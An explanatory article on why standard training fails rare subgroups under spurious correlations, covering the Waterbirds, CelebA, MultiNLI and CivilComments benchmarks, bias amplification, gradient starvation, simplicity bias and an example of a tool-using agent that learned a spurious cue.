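# Why standard training fails rare subgroups, and whether amplifying bias helps them

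## Groups, spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a few categories. Engineers build one by adjusting a model's parameters until its outputs match the right answers on a large set of training examples. They usually judge it by its average accuracy, the share of new examples it gets right. A model can have high average accuracy and still fail on a small, recognisable part of the data. Researchers study such failures under the name "group robustness", and much of their work deals with one cause, spurious correlations. In a spurious correlation, some property of the input tends to accompany the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it, and the model learns to rely on that property.

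*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, compares these models with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. Its medical example is a neural network meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that often relies instead on metal tokens that appear in scans from different hospitals. Many such patterns come from the way people collect data. In a toy example from *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), circles and stars exist in every colour, but the sample happens to contain mostly red circles and purple stars, so colour predicts shape in most cases but gives the wrong answer for a purple circle.

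### Labels, attributes and groups

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, from landbirds. The label *y* is the type of bird, and the spurious attribute *a* is the background, which is either water or land. The bird's shape and plumage are core features, meaning that they determine the label. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

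A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, with these training counts from *ExMap* (2024):

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives the same four counts but swaps the names of the birds and of the backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the data, give waterbirds on land as the group of 56.

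Photographs that follow the usual pattern are bias-aligned, and those that contradict it, such as a gull in a bamboo forest, are bias-conflicting. An example whose attribute carries no information about the label, such as a bird on a plain grey backdrop, is bias-neutral. Waterbirds contains no bias-neutral examples.

A group label records which group an example belongs to. Waterbirds needed no extra work to get group labels, because its makers chose the backgrounds. For most data, someone would have to suspect which attribute matters and then label the examples one at a time.

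### Average loss and worst-group error

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), means choosing the model *f* that minimises the average loss over the *n* training examples:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here *x* is the input and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attribute *a* appears nowhere in the formula. Since every example counts equally, a group's influence on the total is proportional to its size. If *L<sub>g</sub>* is the average loss within group *g*, and *n<sub>g</sub>* the number of its examples, then

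$$L_{\text{avg}}(f) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(f)$$

and the waterbirds on land enter this sum with a weight of 1.2%. Worst-group error ignores size. It is the highest error rate in any group:

$$\text{Err}_{\text{wg}}(f) = \max_{g}\; P\big(f(x) \neq y \mid g\big)$$

Worst-group accuracy is one minus this number, that is, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on.

Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a model is right on 99% of the examples in the common groups, which make up 95% of the data, and on 40% of the rest. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 96%. Doubling its accuracy on the rare examples to 80% would raise the average by only two points. In an extreme case, a rule that uses only the background and ignores the bird classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images correctly (95%) but gets every image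 in both rare groups wrong.

Real networks do better than that rule because they also use the bird. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) took a ResNet-50, a common image network, pretrained on a large, general collection of photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds in the standard way. It correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water, but only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Unlike the training set, the test set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which here gives 97.3%, matching the published average. Weighting all four groups equally would give 85.4%.

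### CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments

Three other datasets recur in this literature.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender. In the training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. Of the 162,770 training photographs, 1,387 show blond men.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs whose second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", compared with 30% of the other pairs, so these negation words serve as the spurious attribute.

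CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. The attribute is whether a comment mentions one of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, female or Black. About 16% of comments that mention one are toxic, compared with 8% of the others.

| Dataset | Average accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% |
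| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% | 57.4% |

These figures come from Liu and colleagues, and later papers often copy them as a baseline. They depend a lot on tuning. Sagawa and colleagues had obtained worst-group accuracies of 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA with standard training. Idrissi and colleagues used the same training objective but tried 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size. They kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data and reached 85.5% and 79.7%. The failure on rare groups appears in all three papers, but part of any improvement over 72.6% or 47.2% may come from better settings rather than from a new method.

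CelebA also shows that a bias-conflicting group is not always rare. If the pattern is that women are blond and men are not, then women with dark hair contradict it. Yet they are the largest group in the training set, with 71,629 examples, and Liu and colleagues' network classified 95.1% of them correctly. It did worse on blond women (89.1%), who fit the pattern but belong to the smaller class.

### Class imbalance, group imbalance and spurious correlation

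The blond women point to a confusion that runs through the subject. Unequal group sizes can arise in several ways, and only some of them tempt a model to use the attribute. Imagine three collections of 1,000 bird photographs, each with two groups of 450 and two groups of 50:

| Collection | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Waterbirds among land scenes / water scenes |
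|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 10% / 10% |
| Group imbalance alone | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 | 50% / 50% |
| Spurious correlation | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 10% / 90% |

Under class imbalance, waterbirds are rare on both backgrounds. A model can improve its overall accuracy by favouring "landbird", which makes it less accurate on waterbirds on both land and water. Under group imbalance alone, the two kinds of bird are equally common and the background does not predict the bird, but few training images show water, so the model may classify birds on water poorly. Under spurious correlation, both birds and both backgrounds are equally common, and a model that uses only the background is right 90% of the time. Giving the two kinds of bird equal weight would correct the class imbalance but would not change the spurious correlation.

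Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate these effects with Bayes' theorem. They treat an input as a combination of core features and attributes, and split the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The factor with *x*<sub>core</sub> alone is the evidence from the bird itself, which stays the same in new data. The factor with *a* contains any bias from the attribute, and *P*(*y*) contains any bias from the class sizes. Dividing the expression for "waterbird" by the one for "landbird" gives the odds of a waterbird, which can be worked out from the Waterbirds counts. A water background multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the class sizes multiply them by 1,113/3,682, or about 0.3. From the background and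 class sizes alone, the odds therefore favour "waterbird" by nearly 6 to 1 in a water scene and "landbird" by more than 60 to 1 in a land scene. In the test images, each kind of bird is split evenly between the backgrounds, so the factor of 19 drops to 1, and a model that learned the old factor makes errors.

These odds do not predict accuracies directly. The odds against a waterbird on land are ten times higher than the odds against a landbird on water, yet Liu and colleagues' network did about equally badly on both.

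The four benchmarks differ in which of these effects they contain. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as having a spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance, and CelebA as having a spurious correlation and class imbalance. They list MultiNLI under attribute imbalance only, and CivilComments under attribute and class imbalance, although most papers use both as tests of spurious correlation. People may disagree about MultiNLI because negation is a strong hint about the label where it occurs, but it occurs in only 7% of the training pairs. The distinction matters in practice, since Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that existing methods help under some of these kinds of shift but not others.

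### Two meanings of "bias amplification"

In much of the literature bias amplification is an unwanted side effect of training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it in models that describe what people are doing in photographs. For each activity they computed a bias score, for example

$$b(\text{cooking}, \text{woman}) = \frac{\text{cooking images with a woman as the cook}}{\text{cooking images with a woman or a man as the cook}}$$

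once from the training annotations and once from the model's predictions on new images. In the training set a man was the cook in 33% of the cooking images. In the predictions a man was the cook in 16%. The score for women thus rose from about 0.66 to 0.84, although the new images came from the same source as the old ones. The model had exaggerated a skew that was already there.

The shift for cooking was larger than average. Across all activities, the score moved an average of 0.05 further toward the existing skew, and 0.072 for activities where one gender already made up more than 70% of the training images. For a second task, recognising objects that appear with people, the average was 0.036. Zhao and colleagues treated this shift as a fault and devised a correction that forces the model's predictions, taken together, to stay near the gender ratios of the training data.

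The other meaning is a deliberate technique. In *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, Li, Liu and Hu (2023) asked whether making a model rely even more on the spurious attribute could help if the model is used at that stage only to identify training examples that break the pattern. Their method, BAM, amplifies the bias by giving each training example an extra adjustable variable, then counts the misclassified examples several times over and continues training. They warn against using the model while its bias is still amplified. From here on, "bias amplification" means this technique unless otherwise specified.

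### The same failure in a tool-using agent

Spurious correlations also affect models that choose actions. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind *Change is Hard*) studied a language model that can call a web search or a Python interpreter while answering a question. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. The training set held 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which the interpreter is useful.

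The researchers added the line "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]" to the start of every factual question, though it has no bearing on whether a search is necessary. Here, the tool a question calls for is the equivalent of the label, and the added line is the equivalent of the background. They then added the same line to the start of mathematics problems and compared the agent's behaviour with and without it.

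On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the agent had not met in training, it searched on 0.9% of problems without the line and 40.1% with it. On problems from the same source as the training set, the rate rose from 2.7% to 22.6%. An agent trained on the same questions without the line searched on only 1.5% of GSM8K problems when the line was present. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the agent could ignore a useless search result and still solve the problem. A developer who checked only final answers would have noticed little wrong. A different cue, an instruction about answer format, cut accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

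The shortcut did not form in every condition. When the researchers attached lines that look like program code to the mathematics problems, the agent's use of Python on factual questions rose by at most about five percentage points, roughly the same as in agents trained without the lines. They explain that the agent had no reliable habit of using Python to associate with the lines, because its accuracy on mathematics stayed flat in training, while its accuracy on factual questions climbed from about 45% to 75%.

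The strength of the correlation also mattered. With the answer-format cue, searching on mathematics problems rose by 21.7 points when the cue had appeared only on factual questions in training, by 11.7 points when 80% of its appearances were on factual questions, and not at all when 70% were. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the location of the threshold is uncertain.

When a cue appears only on factual questions, the group "mathematics problem with the cue" has no training examples, whereas Waterbirds has at least 56 images of waterbirds on land. A method that gives rare examples more weight would have no examples from that group to upweight. The researchers instead deducted half a point of reward for every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary, and the extra searching almost disappeared.

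### The argument for amplifying bias

When the data contains rare examples but nobody has labelled them, the case for deliberately amplifying bias rests on five premises. The first three support any method that, like *Just Train Twice*, trains a first model to find rare examples and then a final model on reweighted data. Amplification in particular also needs the other two.

1. **Standard training relies on the spurious attribute, so its mistakes fall on rare groups.** The Waterbirds accuracies fit this well. CelebA fits it less neatly, since a large bias-conflicting group there does better than a smaller bias-aligned one.

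2. **Giving rare examples more weight in training would help.** The formula for average loss makes this plausible, because 56 images out of 4,795 contribute so little to the sum. It could still fail if the model already fits those 56 images perfectly and simply does not carry over what it learned to new ones.

3. **A biased model's mistakes pick those examples out.** The mistakes in question are mistakes on the training set. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained Waterbirds network made none there, so the first model has to be one that has not yet fitted everything.

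4. **A more biased model picks them out better.** This is the step that Li, Liu and Hu add. If the first model leans harder on the background, it should get more of the gulls in forests wrong and fewer of the ordinary gulls at sea, and its error set (the training examples it misclassifies) should be a cleaner list of rare examples. The premise assumes that the amplified bias is a bias towards the spurious attribute and not towards something else, such as the larger class.

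5. **All this can be tuned without group labels.** Someone has to decide how long to train the first model and how much extra weight its mistakes should get. Liu and colleagues made these choices with group labels on a small validation set, a set of examples held back from training. Li, Liu and Hu propose to do without them and to stop training when the model is about equally accurate on every class.

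## Why gradient training learns the common group and the easy feature first

The Waterbirds accuracies are consistent with standard training relying on the spurious attribute, but they don't show why it does. One possible cause is that rare examples have little influence on training because there are so few of them. Another is that a network may learn to detect a watery background sooner than the shape of a bird, whatever the sizes of the groups. These causes usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse. If group size were the only cause, a biased model would get small groups wrong regardless of their backgrounds, whereas a network affected only by how easy features are to learn would neglect a hard feature even when nothing in the data was rare.

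### How the common group dominates the gradient

Networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. Like the average loss, the gradient is a sum of contributions from the groups, here one common and one rare:

$$L(\theta) = L_1(\theta) + L_0(\theta), \qquad \nabla L = \nabla L_1 + \nabla L_0$$

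Here θ is the parameters, and *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>0</sub> are the summed losses of the common and rare groups, each divided by the total number of examples. An untrained classifier is about equally unsure of every Waterbirds image, so each image contributes a gradient of about the same size. Where the gradients of the 4,555 common images and the 240 rare ones point in opposite directions, the common group's total is about 19 times larger, so the update favors the common group.

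Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, worked out how far this dominance extends. A step that lowers the total loss also lowers the common group's loss if the two gradients point less than 90 degrees apart, that is, if their inner product is positive. It satisfies

$$\langle \nabla L, \nabla L_1 \rangle = \|\nabla L_1\|^2 + \langle \nabla L_0, \nabla L_1 \rangle \;\ge\; \|\nabla L_1\|\,\big(\|\nabla L_1\| - \|\nabla L_0\|\big)$$

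and is therefore positive wherever the common group's gradient is the longer of the two. Under their assumptions this can fail only in small balls around the points where the common group's gradient is zero. Almost everywhere else, training on all the data also trains the common group. The rare group has no such guarantee. For linear regression, Bachoc and colleagues prove that there is a region, possibly a large one, in which steps on the full data do nothing to reduce the rare group's loss and can increase it.

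Their main theorem concerns the places where training can stop. These are the critical points, where the gradient is zero. Each critical point θ̂ of the full loss has a twin θ̂<sub>1</sub>, which is a critical point of the common group's loss alone, and the two are close:

$$\|\hat\theta - \hat\theta_1\| \le \frac{4\tau}{\delta}$$

Here τ is an upper limit on the rare group's influence, since neither the length of its gradient nor the curvature of its loss exceeds τ anywhere in the region under study. The lower limit δ is the least sharply the common group's loss can curve, in any direction, near its own critical points. If the common loss is a valley, adding the rare loss tilts it slightly, which moves the lowest point a little, and moves it further if the valley floor is flat. τ is smaller when the rare group is smaller or its members differ less from one another.

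A one-parameter example from the same work shows why gradient descent can take a long time to cover the short distance between twins. Let the common loss be *x*²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the rare loss be 0.01(*x* − *c*)²/2, which is lowest at *c*. Their sum is lowest at about 0.0099*c*. Starting from −2*c* with a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent needs about 525 steps to reach 0, the solution that ignores the rare group. The remaining distance is only about half a per cent of the total, but covering 99% of it takes about 455 more steps because the gradient shrinks as the parameter nears the minimum.

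### The delay on photographs and census records

To measure the gap in a real network, Bachoc and colleagues took the automobiles and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and discarded automobiles until they made up about 3% of the data. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50 used on Waterbirds, on the trucks alone, then continued training it on both kinds of vehicle. This second stage changed the parameters by only 0.6% of their norm, or overall length, but took an average of 469 epochs (passes over the training data) across 30 runs. Training on trucks alone does not teach a classifier to answer "automobile", so this small change in the parameters separates a useless classifier from a working one.

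The figure of 469 epochs overstates the delay in ordinary training, which doesn't start from a trucks-only solution. Starting from that solution, the network needed 600 epochs to classify 99% of the training automobiles correctly, compared with 140 from random parameters. Reaching 99% accuracy over both classes took 100 epochs, but stopping there left a much higher loss on the automobiles. The rare group is also a whole class, so the experiment is a fair test of the effect of group size alone, but it includes no misleading background.

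Other tests compared the time to reach 90% training accuracy overall with the time to reach 90% on the rare group. When the researchers cut one of CIFAR-10's ten classes from 5,000 images to 50, ResNet-18 took 292% longer on that class. The delay was 450% for the smallest network they tried and 145% for the largest, and it disappeared when the class kept 4,000 images. In census records, the delay was 416% for high-income women, who made up 3% of the training data. In satellite photographs, it was 45% for bluish images, which made up about 3%. These two tests used different networks, but the ninefold difference in delay suggests that a group's share of the data is only part of the explanation.

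Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, but longer training has limits. With a method that adds decision trees one batch at a time, accuracy on high-income women rose from 55% to 85% on the training records but only from 53% to 60% on new ones, which suggests memorisation.

Their theorem also requires the common group's loss to curve in every direction at its critical points. Large networks usually have many directions in which the parameters can move without changing any output, which makes δ zero and the bound infinite. Bachoc and colleagues point out that a small penalty on large weights would generally restore the curvature, but they trained their image networks without one. A network trained only on trucks can also always lower its loss a little by becoming more confident, so it never reaches a minimum. The CIFAR experiment therefore fits the theorem's general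 explanation but doesn't meet its conditions.

### Simplicity bias

Group sizes alone cannot explain why a network would use the background. In Waterbirds, the bird matches the label in every training image and the background in only 95% of them, so a learner that selected the most predictive feature would use the bird. But networks tend to fit simple patterns before complex ones, a tendency called "simplicity bias". Many researchers consider it an advantage because simple rules often carry over to new data. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) argues that it can also harm a group because that group is more complex for the model, even when the data is balanced and contains no obvious shortcut.

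Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made the idea precise for artificial data. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. One piece is enough if positive examples lie on the right and negative ones on the left, but if they alternate in several bands, the boundary needs a piece between each pair of neighbouring bands.

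In one experiment, researchers joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing zeros with automobiles and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the answer. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. Given both halves, GoogLeNet and three other networks used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between examples left their outputs essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

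Since the digit was never wrong, those networks could ignore the photograph without losing accuracy on similar data. In a second experiment, ignoring the harder inputs did reduce accuracy. Shah and colleagues gave small networks one simple input that could give at most 95% accuracy and several banded inputs that could each give 100%. The networks used only the simple input and scored 94% to 95% on new data, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. When the researchers removed the simple input, the same networks learned the banded ones and scored 100%.

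These results come from constructed data. Shah and colleagues "hypothesize" that spurious features in real data are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work had to use datasets assembled from parts because it lacked a general definition of a feature.

The evidence for Waterbirds is more direct. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a ResNet-50 on it. Every few epochs, they recorded the network's outputs for photos of landbirds on land, using the whole image, only the bird, and only the background. The outputs settled much faster for the backgrounds than for the birds. The network therefore learns the background faster on this dataset, although the background predicts the label less well than the bird does.

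### Gradient starvation

Learning the background first would do little harm if the network then learned the bird at its normal pace. Gradient starvation is an account of why it may not. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy. With labels of +1 and −1, it depends on the margin *m*, which is the label times the model's output and is positive when the model is right:

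$$\ell(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right), \qquad -\ell'(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The second expression measures how strongly an example influences the parameter update. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at 2 and less than 0.01 at 5. Once the background has given the common images large margins, those images have almost no influence on further updates, including the ones that would have taught the network about birds.

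Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, where it concerns how often each feature occurs. Suppose all examples of a class contain feature A, a tenth of them also contain feature B, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Either feature alone is then enough to identify the class. They proved that when the network is 99.99% confident on examples with only A, its confidence on an example with only B is at most 72%.

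They also derived how long the network takes to learn each of two classes:

$$\frac{t_2}{t_1} \approx \frac{\|x_1\|}{\|x_2\|} \cdot \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

where *p* is a class's share of the data and ‖*x*‖ the size of its input. Numbers and strength of signal trade off against each other. A class 19 times rarer takes 19 times as long, unless its input is correspondingly larger. The derivation assumes that each class consists of one input repeated many times, which is far from a set of photographs.

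In their experiment with real images, they brightened pictures of dogs, darkened pictures of cats, and trained a network to tell them apart. The network scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. Every training picture had the brightness cue, which was also easy to detect, so we can't tell from this result whether the network relied on the cue because it was common or because it was easy.

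Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, restated the effect in terms of strength. Write *s*<sub>1</sub> for the strength of feature 1 in the training data and *z*<sub>2</sub>* for the fully trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening the first feature makes the network learn less about the second. The researchers proved this for two features whenever the first is stronger and training couples them slightly. In their illustration, two curved bands of points on a plane touch so that no straight line separates them, and a network learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. Moving the bands slightly apart makes a straight line possible, and the network then uses the horizontal axis and ignores the vertical one. When the researchers penalised large outputs, so that every example kept influencing training,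 the curved boundary returned.

The proof holds in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where networks are so wide that their output is almost a linear function of their parameters. The features of these networks are fixed from the start, and training only changes how much they use each one. Networks of practical size, however, build their features during training.

### Gradient steps worked by hand

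A model with two weights is small enough to show numbers and ease acting together. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. The core input always agrees with the label but is faint, with the value 0.5*y*. The spurious input has full strength. It equals *y* in the common 95% of examples and −*y* in the rare 5%. Logistic regression adds up the two inputs with weights *w<sub>c</sub>* and *w<sub>s</sub>*, which gives the margins

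$$m_{\text{common}} = 0.5\,w_c + w_s, \qquad m_{\text{rare}} = 0.5\,w_c - w_s$$

Let *p*(*m*) = 1/(1 + *e<sup>m</sup>*) be the pull of an example. With a learning rate of 1, each step adds the following amounts to the weights:

$$\Delta w_c = 0.5\,\big[0.95\,p(m_{\text{common}}) + 0.05\,p(m_{\text{rare}})\big]$$

$$\Delta w_s = 0.95\,p(m_{\text{common}}) - 0.05\,p(m_{\text{rare}})$$

All examples push the core weight up. The common and rare examples disagree about the spurious weight.

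Both weights start at zero, so every margin is 0 and every pull is 0.5. The first step gives *w<sub>c</sub>* = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and *w<sub>s</sub>* = 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45. The common margin becomes 0.125 + 0.45 = 0.575 and the rare margin becomes 0.125 − 0.45 = −0.325, so the model classifies all common examples correctly and all rare ones incorrectly. In the second step, each common example has a pull of 0.36 and each rare one has a pull of 0.58. But rare examples make up only 5% of the data, so *w<sub>s</sub>* rises by another 0.31 and *w<sub>c</sub>* by only 0.19.

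| Step | *w<sub>c</sub>* | *w<sub>s</sub>* | Common loss | Rare loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 1.52 | 1.92 | 0.07 | 1.43 | 0.13 |

The average loss falls at every step in the table while the rare loss doubles. The rare loss peaks at about step 16. By then the gradient from the common examples has almost vanished, and the gradient from the few rare ones, which the model gets badly wrong, begins to outweigh it. The rare loss then declines slowly, and the model first classifies the rare examples correctly after nearly 90 steps.

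The first step also shows what each cause contributes. If the core input has size *b* and the common share is α, the rare margin changes by half of *b*² − (2α − 1), so the rare loss rises at first only if

$$2\alpha - 1 > b^2$$

The example meets the condition because 0.9 is greater than 0.25. If the core input is as strong as the spurious one (*b* = 1), the condition fails and the rare loss falls from the first step, even though the rare group is only 5% of the data. With the faint core input, the condition fails once the rare group exceeds 37.5% of the data. In this model, neither a small group nor a faint core feature is enough alone to meet the condition.

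Fazla and Hashemi prove a general version for networks in the NTK regime. They write β<sup>s</sup> and β<sup>c</sup> for the strengths of the spurious and core features. If β<sup>s</sup>(2α − 1) > β<sup>c</sup>, then for some time after training starts, the expected loss is above log 2 (0.69, the loss of a model that has learned nothing) on rare examples and below it on common ones. If strength is the square of an input's size, this is exactly the condition above. But they don't define "strength", so nobody can check the inequality on a set of photographs before training.

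### A core feature that takes two inputs

In the hand-worked model both features are there from the start, and the network only has to weight them. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a network that has to build its core feature. Each example is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on the first two:

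$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third input is the spurious feature. It equals the label except in a share λ of the examples, which form the rare group. The other inputs are noise.

XOR is hard to learn because neither input predicts the label on its own. Among examples with *x*<sub>1</sub> = +1, half have each label, so the average of *x*<sub>1</sub>*y* is zero. The average of *x*<sub>3</sub>*y* is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 when 10% of the examples are rare. Training therefore gets a clear signal from the spurious input at once, but only a faint one from the core inputs, through neurons whose random starting weights happen to combine them.

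The network has one hidden layer of *p* neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max\big(0,\; w_j \cdot x\big)$$

Neuron *j* sums the inputs with weights *w<sub>j</sub>*, replaces a negative sum with zero, and adds the result to the network's output with weight *a<sub>j</sub>*. Both sets of weights start small and random. Every training step uses fresh examples, so the network cannot succeed by memorising. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide the training into three phases.

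Phase Ia is very short. A neuron helps predict the label from *x*<sub>3</sub> only if its weight on *x*<sub>3</sub> has the same sign as its output weight. Random starting values give about half the neurons the wrong sign, and training soon flips it.

In Phase Ib the weights on *x*<sub>3</sub> grow exponentially, since each step adds an amount proportional to their current size. The XOR weights can grow at a similar proportional rate, but from a much smaller base. Each step also adds a small fixed amount to both kinds of weight, and this amount is about √*d* times smaller for XOR, or about 100 times smaller with 10,000 inputs. At the end of the phase the network's answer is *x*<sub>3</sub> on almost every example, and its margins on the two groups are about equal in size and opposite in sign.

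Phase II takes up most of the training. The common examples now have a large margin γ, so they pull less, and the growth of the spurious weight slows down:

$$w_{\text{sp}}^{(t+1)} - w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)} \approx \eta\, w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)}\left(1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\right)$$

where η is the learning rate. The growth of the XOR weights is mostly proportional to *e*<sup>−γ</sup>, so it becomes weaker as the common margin increases. This is gradient starvation again, now in a network that learns its own features.

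By the theorem, the network's accuracy at the end of this phase tends to 1 on the common group and to 0 on the rare group as *d* grows. By then the network has trained on roughly as many examples as it would have needed to learn XOR without the spurious feature.

The result has a demanding condition: λ must shrink faster than 1/log *d*, so the rare share goes to zero as the number of inputs grows. The growth formula shows why. The spurious weight stops growing when the bracket reaches zero, at a margin of

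$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

At the balance point, the few rare examples, which the model gets badly wrong, contribute as much to the gradient as the many common examples, which it gets nearly right. If rare examples make up 5% of the data, this happens at a margin of about 2.9. The rare share must keep shrinking for training to stay short of the balance point as long as the theorem requires. Phase I does not need this condition.

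For a constant rare share LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations with 100 inputs. When the share was large enough, the spurious weights rose and then fell, and several neurons picked up XOR at around step 500. The network went on to classify both groups correctly. It never lost the spurious feature, which remained in a separate set of neurons. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, the XOR weight grows at the rate

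$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

which comes to 0.40 for a rare share of 10% and 0.09 for 1%. Cutting the share by a factor of ten thus makes the core feature grow about four times more slowly. A proof for the whole network at a constant share is still missing.

Waterbirds resembles the simulations more than the theorem. Its rare share is fixed at 5%, and the network that Liu and colleagues trained got about 73% of both rare groups right, while one would expect almost none from the theorem. The network was also pretrained, so it didn't have to learn bird features from scratch. But it trained repeatedly on the same 240 rare images, while the simulated network received new examples at every step.

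### Whether networks learn the two features in turn

The theory so far suggests a sequence in which the network first learns the spurious feature and later, if at all, the core one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, dispute that this holds in general. They trained small networks on data where both features are rules about +1 and −1 inputs, and varied the complexity of each rule and how often the two agreed. One type of rule was parity, the product of several inputs, of which XOR is the simplest case. Parity gives a network almost nothing to go on until it has found all the inputs involved. The other type was the staircase, which depends on the sign of a sum such as

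$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$$

A network can learn a staircase function one term at a time, using each term to learn the next. When the core staircase had 14 inputs, the spurious one had 7, and the two agreed on 90% of examples, the network learned the early terms of both at the same time.

This matters for any method that trains a first model briefly and collects its mistakes. If the model has learned part of each feature, its mistakes include common examples with an unusual core feature as well as rare examples. Qiu and colleagues constructed a case in which such methods fail completely. They consider staircases closer to real data than parities, because the loss falls in a similar way during training, and a bird's colour gives some hint of its kind before the network has learned its shape. XOR has no easy first term, which favours learning the features one after the other. Even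 there, LaBonte and Muthukumar acknowledge that the two kinds of learning overlap in Phase Ia and when the share of rare examples is constant.

A second objection is that some spurious features are hard to learn. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) calls a spurious feature harmful if it is easier to learn than the core feature and benign if it is harder. The boundary is probably less sharp, since Qiu and colleagues found that a spurious rule almost as complex as the core rule still slowed learning of the core rule considerably. Even so, a spurious feature that is learned slowly would break the link between early mistakes and rare groups.

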